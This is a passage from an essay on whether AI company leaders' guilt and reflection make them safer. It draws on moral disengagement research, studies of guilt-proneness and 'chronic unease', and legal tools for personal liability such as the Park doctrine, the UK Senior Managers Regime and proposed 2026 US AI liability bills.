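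Some of the evidence comes from a 1975 experiment in which Bandura and two colleagues let volunteers punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Volunteers chose stronger shocks when they decided as a group than when each was personally responsible. They also chose stronger shocks when they had heard the people they were punishing described as animals. Bandura also cites the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. That study is weaker support because the experimenter had told the guards that they could create "a sense of fear" (Scientific American's *The Psychology of Tyranny*).

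More recent research concerns ordinary workplaces. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled earlier studies and found that moral disengagement is associated with more misconduct at work. *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct* suggests that people prone to disengagement feel less guilt when they make excuses immediately after misbehaving than when they do not.

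### The execution teams

Few people face a conflict between their job and their conscience as directly as those who carry out the death penalty. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states: the teams that carry out executions, the support teams that comfort the families of the victim and the prisoner, and guards who take no part in executions. Michael Osofsky, then a student, conducted 246 interviews, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*.

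The execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, disowning personal responsibility and dehumanising prisoners. The support teams rejected such reasoning more strongly than the uninvolved guards did. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how the work is divided. One person straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms and the head, so nobody has to feel that he killed the prisoner. A guard at another prison, San Quentin, who had strapped legs at 126 executions, said, "I wasn't the executioner."

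The interviews do not show that the job caused the attitudes. Men who already believed in the death penalty may have been more willing to join the team, and those it troubled may have left. But Bandura reports that members of the support teams disengaged more as they took part in more executions, which fits the idea that people adapt to the work. Some noticed this in themselves, including one man who said "It affected me that it didn't affect me" after the first execution had upset him and the next few had not.

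He was reflecting while still on the team. His remark is a useful corrective to Arendt because a person can notice that his conscience has gone quiet without changing what he does. This does not mean he should have resigned, since he may have been right that the executions were just.

### Does guilt make better leaders?

The research that comes closest to connecting guilt with leadership is *Uneasy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, by Schaumberg and Flynn (2012). They studied guilt-proneness, a lasting tendency to feel guilty about one's own misdeeds, in three ways:

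- Participants read descriptions of behaviour and rated the guilt-prone kind as a better sign of leadership potential.
- Strangers took a personality test and then worked in groups without an appointed leader. The guilt-prone ones did more of the leading. Krakovsky (2012) reports that each group had four or five members.
- Colleagues rated young managers from a range of industries, and judged the guilt-prone ones to be more capable leaders. A sense of responsibility for others helped to explain the link.

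These results contradict the idea that guilt is simply a handicap in business. However, the researchers measured who looks like a leader, not who prevents accidents. Stanford GSB's *Feeling Guilty?* reports that the same two researchers later linked guilt-proneness to lower absenteeism, but that study did not retest the leadership results.

It also matters whom a leader feels guilty towards. Becky Schaumberg said that people who feel guilty towards their organisation will try to live up to its expectations. According to *Guilty tendencies produce better business leaders* (Watkins, 2012), that may mean supporting layoffs to keep a firm profitable. An AI executive who feels guilty about disappointing her investors might therefore release a model too early.

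Guilt can also lead people to treat third parties unfairly. In experiments that Ilona de Hooge and colleagues published in 2011, people who felt guilty towards one person gave that person more, but took it from a third person's share instead of their own. A chief executive who has just met a grieving family might move her best engineers to the fault that killed their son, and away from a worse one that has not killed anybody yet.

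### Uneasy managers

Safety researchers who study hazardous industries have long recommended a different feeling, "chronic unease", which is a manager's constant wariness about risk. It resembles the fear that Jonas wanted people to cultivate.

*Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) found only "limited evidence" on which to base a definition of chronic unease. It drew five themes from nine articles that used the term: pessimism, a tendency to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking, and the ability to imagine what might go wrong. For *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers* (2016), Fruhen and Flin interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy industry about their experience of it. Fruhen has described chronic unease as "a healthy scepticism about one's own decisions" in myosh's *How chronic unease can contribute to good OHS outcomes*.

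The idea is plausible, but these two studies clarify a concept and describe managers' experience. They do not compare accident rates under uneasy and complacent managers, so they cannot show that unease saves lives. Risktec's *Chronic unease* acknowledges that unease may produce needless concerns and slower decisions, but weighs these against the consequences of a major accident. The balance depends on the industry. On an oil platform, many false alarms are tolerable if each stops production for a day and one fire could kill everyone on board.

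Some limited evidence about chief executives themselves comes from a study described by the University of Aberdeen, which surveyed 76 people who reported directly to the chief executives of European air traffic organisations and interviewed nine senior managers. Participants said that social competence and knowledge of safety did most to make a chief executive good for safety, followed by motivation, problem-solving, personality and leadership skills. They did not list guilt or unease by name, and seem to have cared more about whether the chief executive understood safety and would listen to bad news.

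In 2017 Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau compared American chief executives by the natural disasters that had struck where they grew up. Executives from places with some deaths, but not extreme numbers, ran their companies more aggressively than other executives. Those from the worst-hit places were more cautious. The study did not measure reflection, but it suggests that future leaders can learn the wrong lesson from surviving a danger. Executives who release a dangerous technology and are lucky enough to avoid harm may learn the same lesson.

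### People who reflect for a living

If thinking about right and wrong reliably improved conduct, ethics professors should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects at American universities about matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. They could check what people actually did for some of these.

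The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not behave clearly better on any. About 60% of them thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with fewer than 20% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of non-philosophers. In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They confirmed the main result, except that their ethicists reported eating less meat.

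Bandura's theory offers an explanation. He thought that almost everyone is virtuous in the abstract, and that people differ in how easily they excuse themselves in particular cases. Ethicists work on abstract questions, and they may also be skilled at finding reasons why a rule does not apply to a particular choice of their own, such as what to eat for dinner.

The finding gives little reason to expect that philosophy courses for executives would make AI safer, but it does not show that reflection never changes behavior. Schwitzgebel later joined Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer in an experiment with more than a thousand students at a Californian university. They randomly assigned discussion groups to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus receipts showed that meat purchases fell from 52% to 45% among students in the meat groups and did not change in the others.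 The difference was modest, and giving up a burger is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product launch. Still, these students had thought about one specific act that they would soon have a chance to repeat, and professional ethicists may do this less often than we assume.

This evidence makes the second premise plausible for reflection about a particular decision, but doubtful for reflection in general. The third premise needs more qualification. Reflection tends to make a leader's decisions safer when she considers the people she endangers and is ready to change her mind, but it may make her more dangerous if she reflects to feel better about a decision she has already made.

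### Feelings that outsiders cannot check

Even if a leader's remorse improves her decisions, the public has no reliable way to detect it. Suppose half of all executives whose products have killed someone feel remorse. Suppose also that nine in ten of these executives express remorse in public, and that eight in ten of the others do too because their advisers tell them to. Hearing an executive express remorse should then raise our confidence that she feels it from 50% to only about 53%.

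Andreessen, by contrast, may understate how much he reflects. Many founders admire decisiveness, which may have given him a reason to boast that he doesn't introspect. Futrelle suspects that the remark was more of a performance than a fact. When asked what drives him, Andreessen joked that answering "would require introspection", then said that he tries to become a better version of himself and to reach better conclusions. So he does reflect on how well he is doing, though perhaps not on whether his actions are right. Regulators should judge him by what his firm funds and by what it does when it learns that a product has hurt someone.

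Expressing anguish publicly can also take the place of action. An executive who has told three interviewers how badly she sleeps may feel that she has already made some amends. Her board should ask what she has changed since the last interview.

The studies of guilt and unease do not directly test Williams's prediction that reluctant leaders commit fewer needless wrongs. A reluctant executive may still approve everything and only feel worse about it.

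### What institutions can supply

The fourth premise, that institutions cannot replace a leader's own reflection, is only partly true. Feelings are hard to mandate, but a well-designed procedure can make people examine their decisions.

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of experiments, many of them on students, in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody. This expectation made people think more carefully only if they learned of it before making up their minds and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy, and be interested in how they had reached their decision. Under these conditions, people looked for flaws in their own reasoning before anybody else could find them. People who knew what the audience thought drifted towards its opinion, and those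 who had already committed themselves defended what they had done.

Later work by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues complicates one part of this. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable only for how they reasoned. That is a good reason to judge executives by results when there are many results to judge. With a catastrophe there may be only one result, and it comes too late, so for the gravest risks society has to examine how leaders make decisions.

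Many boards do not meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A chief executive who helped choose her directors knows what they want to hear, and if she presents a launch to them after announcing the date, she will defend it. An outside panel that questions her before the announcement, and whose views she cannot predict, is more likely to make her think. Questioning her early also addresses Anderson's complaint, in *Technologists & Ethicists*, that technologists put off the moral questions until they have something that works, when it is too late to stop. Legal liability may make executives reflect too, as research on bankers who risked their own money suggests.

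Written principles seem to do much less. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a survey in which AI practitioners reported that ethics guidelines do not change how people in the technology industry behave. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI, in which participants connected their professional judgement with their own experience and feelings. This is encouraging, but it shows only what participants said during the exercises, not whether they later stopped a system that they should have stopped.

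Institutions also depend on the people who run them. A panel can ask only the questions it thinks of, and the chief executive often knows about a danger first. If she does not want to know, she can choose a friendly panel, tell it little and treat its report as a formality. Her willingness to examine her own conduct is therefore most valuable when a danger is too new for anyone to have written a rule about it. Bandura concluded that societies cannot rely entirely on individuals to prevent cruelty, and he wanted both humane personal standards and safeguards against the misuse of power.

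All these findings apply less well to AI companies. The executioners killed one known person in front of them, whereas an AI executive's possible victims are strangers, most of whom will probably never come to harm. That should make disengagement easier for her. Bandura notes that in Stanley Milgram's experiments, people were less willing to obey orders to give shocks when they could see and hear the victim suffer. Uneasy managers on an oil platform can learn from frequent small accidents which of their worries are sound. The head of an AI company who worries about extinction gets no such feedback, because a false alarm and a disaster she has averted look the same. Unlike AI executives, the young managers in Schaumberg and Flynn's research had not gone through years of selection by investors looking for people who never hesitate.

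The evidence from AI is thin. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of the technology, describes many participants who favoured unrestricted development and set moral questions aside because they thought morality was either a solved problem or not a matter for technology. The interviews do not show how these attitudes affected what anyone built. A better test would compare release decisions at several AI companies before and after their leaders had to start answering an outside panel's questions ahead of each release. Companies could make this possible by recording who objected to each release, what the chief executive replied, and whether she changed anything.

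## Holding leaders to account by law

The law cannot make an executive feel remorse, but it can require her to do much of what a remorseful person would do, such as paying for the damage from an accident and preventing another. On one view, that is all the public needs. The man who put the gauge warning in a drawer might have replaced the gauges, whatever he felt, if he had stood to lose more than his bonus by ignoring the warning.

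Leaders have to face the threat of legal penalties personally. If a court fines only the company, the shareholders pay, and the leader who made the decision may lose nothing.

### Rats in the warehouse

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict a manager of certain offences her company committed without proving that she took part in them or knew about them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975).

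John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found signs of rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, including mouse droppings beside bales of Jello, one of which had been gnawed. After a second letter, in January 1972, Park consulted his head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore vice-president was already dealing with the problem. Park did not think he could do anything more constructive. In March the inspectors found that the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

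Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He told the jury that Acme was so large that he had to leave sanitation to "dependable subordinates". But he admitted that mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, and that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It held that managers have a duty to seek out and correct violations of the food law and, above all, to set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors have to show that a manager's position gave her the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that she failed to do so. Her title alone is not enough to convict her. The majority accepted that these demands were "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect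 as much from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" over products that affect its health.

The decision left a manager one defence, that she was powerless to prevent the violation. If she produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power to prevent it. Park's lawyers had not asked the judge to put this question to the jury. Doing so might not have helped him, since the majority remarked that a president who cannot control daily conditions in 874 shops may still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

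Park's offence was to let food sit where rodents could reach it, so prosecutors did not have to show that any customer fell ill. A similar law for AI could apply to an executive whose reckless release happened to harm nobody, but legislators would first have to define an unsafe release as clearly as Congress had defined adulterated food.

### Is it fair to punish someone who took charge of a hazard?

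Park had some warning, because the Philadelphia letter told him that his system of delegation was not working. The doctrine is harder to defend against a manager who had none. The argument for punishing her anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. She freely took charge of an activity that endangers people who cannot protect themselves from it.
2. She can do more than they can to prevent the harm, and she gains from the activity.
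3. When prevention fails, it is fairer for the burden to fall on her than on them.
4. So it is fair to punish her without proving that she was personally at fault.

The first three steps are a good reason to make her pay compensation, but they do not justify punishing her, because a court that convicts her also declares that she did something wrong, and her agreement to the rule does not make that true. If a football club persuaded its goalkeeper to sign a contract under which he went to prison whenever the team lost, he still would not deserve the sentence.

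H. L. A. Hart thought punishment was fair only if people had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. An executive who can turn down the job has one such opportunity, but once she has accepted the job and taken every reasonable precaution, she has no further opportunity to avoid breaking the law.

Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Park*, thought the majority had described what was in effect a negligence standard, and he agreed with it. He objected that the trial judge had told the jurors to decide whether Park was "responsible" without defining the word. In Stewart's view, this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

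Whether technology leaders can use this defence depends largely on what "powerless" means. Amina paid for every test her engineers recommended, but her dam software still failed. She could not have found the fault, though she could have prevented the deaths by never selling the software. If that counts as having the power to prevent them, the defence is useless to anyone who runs a technology company, since they could all have chosen to build nothing. If a court instead asks what a careful executive would have done in her place, the defence protects Amina but not Boris, who skipped his tests.

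How much fault the law should require also depends on the penalty. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, after a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had no proof that either man knew the eggs were contaminated, but the leading opinion held that they had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak. A $50 fine without proof of carelessness is a small injustice at worst, but a court should require at least negligence before it sends an executive to prison.

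### Named duties for bankers

Negligence is easier to prove when it is clear in advance whose job it is to prevent a failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. Its recommendations led to the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms.

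Under the regime, regulators must approve each of a bank's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. The bank also draws up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise her, but they must prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her job. The government had intended to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

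The case most like a technology leader's is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which immediately began to fail, and many customers had trouble using their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to show that he knew the system would fail.

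An AI company could draw up a similar map, naming the person who approves each release and the person who decides whether to report a violent user to the police. The two sides in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are still arguing about who made the decision on reporting.

Reviews of the regime have been favourable but rest on weak evidence. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Those firms were answering their own regulator, and a survey of opinions cannot measure how many failures the regime prevented. In 2019 the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Fines for individuals have been rare, which might mean that managers have become more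 careful or that regulators seldom pursue them. Firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government proposed reforms meant to halve the burden.

### Bankers with their own money at stake

Nineteenth-century banking provides better evidence that personal liability changes what leaders do. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a change in family law to compare bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a bride's money and other movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law took effect. Two bankers with equally rich wives might therefore have had very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

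Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital. They were slower to admit losses, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Youth alone would not explain that pattern, though men who married later may also have been younger and bolder.

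Liability might also have made bankers too timid to finance useful new technology. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists looked for this effect among about 1,000 manufacturers that could invest in steam power. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more banking capital, and it made no difference whether the bankers managing it had married before or after the law changed.

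These results do not show that the more exposed bankers had better consciences, since a man afraid of losing his wife's inheritance may lend carefully without thinking about his depositors. That is what people who want the law to work regardless of feelings would hope for. But modern executives are less exposed, because companies commonly insure them and promise to cover their legal costs.

The larger difficulty is that a catastrophe can cost far more than anyone owns. Suppose an executive worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but her own expected loss is at most $1 million, because no court can take more than she has. If removing the risk would cost her $2 million, she would be better off leaving it in place, even though removing it would prevent $100 million in expected damage. For the gravest risks,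 the law has to act before the harm occurs, by punishing dangerous conduct as it did in Park's case or by letting a regulator forbid it.

### The American proposals of 2026

Three American proposals from 2026 would change who pays or faces punishment after an AI system does serious harm.

| Proposal | What it would do | Does it reach individuals? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protect developers from liability for mass harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly | It makes nobody liable, and an executive might try to claim its protection | In a Senate committee in late March; OpenAI disowned the liability shield in May, and Illinois enacted a different bill in July |
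| Future of Life Institute model bill | Make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault | Probably, if they manage development from day to day | A template published in July, with no force until a state enacts it |
| Florida's criminal proposal | Impose criminal penalties when a company's chatbot takes part in a crime | It targets companies, though the attorney general is examining executives' involvement | Not yet drafted in September; he plans to seek a law in the session that begins in March 2027 |

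SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have limited AI developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It covered disasters that involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and those in which an AI system, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime for a person. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it and reported on its model would not have been liable unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have excused negligence. The gene-therapy executive who never thought of testing whether her virus could spread was negligent but not reckless, so an AI company with a leader like her could have escaped liability.

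The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", and OpenAI testified in its favour. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The last entry in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), from 27 March, shows it in committee with a deadline of 24 April. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that in May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said that OpenAI had been silent on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. This was an understandable mistake, since the shield was the main benefit the bill offered developers.

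OpenAI and Anthropic backed a stronger bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that it requires large developers to hire independent auditors and to disclose how they plan to limit catastrophic risks. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. These duties apply to companies and are more about preventing harm than compensating for it.

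*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) takes the opposite approach to SB 3444. This model bill, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, treats the most powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long treated blasting with explosives. Developers would have to pay for a catastrophe even if they had followed industry practice. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously or unexpectedly, so a responsibility gap would not prevent victims from recovering their losses.

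The model bill also counts as a developer anyone with daily authority over how a developer builds, tests or releases its models. This would probably cover most chief executives. It excludes passive investors and board members without such authority, which may tempt a founder to leave the daily decisions to a deputy and ask few questions. The bill cancels contracts that make outside businesses cover a developer's liability, but it does not stop a company from covering its own chief executive's liability. A chief executive could therefore be liable and still lose none of her own money, unlike the New England bankers.

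One argument for strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, is that victims may be unable to get that proof. A few companies make the important choices about design, training and safety internally, and as the Future of Life Institute (2026) puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see". Reasonable care also cannot remove all the danger, and under a negligence rule the victims of a careful company bear the remaining losses themselves. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule makes a company consider how carefully to do something dangerous, while strict liability also makes it consider how much of it to do, or whether to do it at all.

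None of these arguments depends on a manager having done wrong, so they justify compensation better than punishment. One objection is that developers cannot charge for all the good their products do, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they may give up work that would have helped people on balance. The other problem is that a company, like its chief executive, can owe more than it can pay. American nuclear law deals with this by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, although it also caps what they owe. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not require insurance.

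Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI chatbots contribute to crimes. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that these might include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state. They would apply to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

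Uthmeier admits that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", and says his office is looking into how involved executives were and how much they knew. Both questions concern personal fault, so he seems to have in mind a narrower liability for executives than the *Park* doctrine allows. His draft will also have to specify whose intentions count when a chatbot "participates" in a crime. If no one's intentions count, the state could convict a company whose staff had all been careful.

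In a civil suit filed in June, Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers and seeks to hold OpenAI executive Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the legal basis for similar claims in three other suits, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

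### Lawsuits and apologies

The threat of a lawsuit can discourage leaders from expressing remorse or admitting fault. Massachusetts passed the first American apology law in 1986, after a driver killed a state senator's daughter and never apologised, apparently because he feared an apology would be used against him in court. Under the law, an expression of sympathy after an accident cannot be used as proof of fault. British Columbia's later act also protects outright admissions of fault.

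Whether an apology accepts blame matters to victims. In an experiment published in 2003, the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and was offering a settlement. About 52% were inclined to accept when he did not apologise, 35% when he only expressed sympathy, and 73% when he apologised and took the blame. The injuries were imaginary, but the result suggests that laws which protect only expressions of sympathy may encourage the kind of apology that victims like least.

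Apology laws do not reliably prevent lawsuits either. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found that American doctors who do not perform surgery were more likely to be sued after their state passed one. An apology may have alerted some patients to errors they would not otherwise have discovered, which would benefit those patients even though insurers had hoped for fewer lawsuits.

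Protecting full admissions from use in court also has a drawback. An executive could confess to the families in a letter and then deny everything at trial. When the other evidence is inside her company, her confession may be the best proof the families have. A fair law would protect the apology but still make the company hand over the related records.

Strict liability would ease the conflict. If a company has to compensate the victims whether or not anyone was careless, its lawyers have less reason to strike "we were wrong" out of a letter. They would still worry about criminal charges and about punitive damages, the extra sums that some courts award for especially bad conduct.

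Penalties can also replace guilt with a calculation. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. The US Supreme Court similarly worried about companies treating a criminal fine as a "license fee". A billionaire could easily see a fine this way, but would find it harder to see a prison sentence or a ban from the industry as a fee.

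Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet before a disaster. American aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations, because they would rather learn about near misses than punish the pilots. An AI law could likewise waive penalties for executives who immediately report a dangerous failure, but not for anyone who knowingly hid one.
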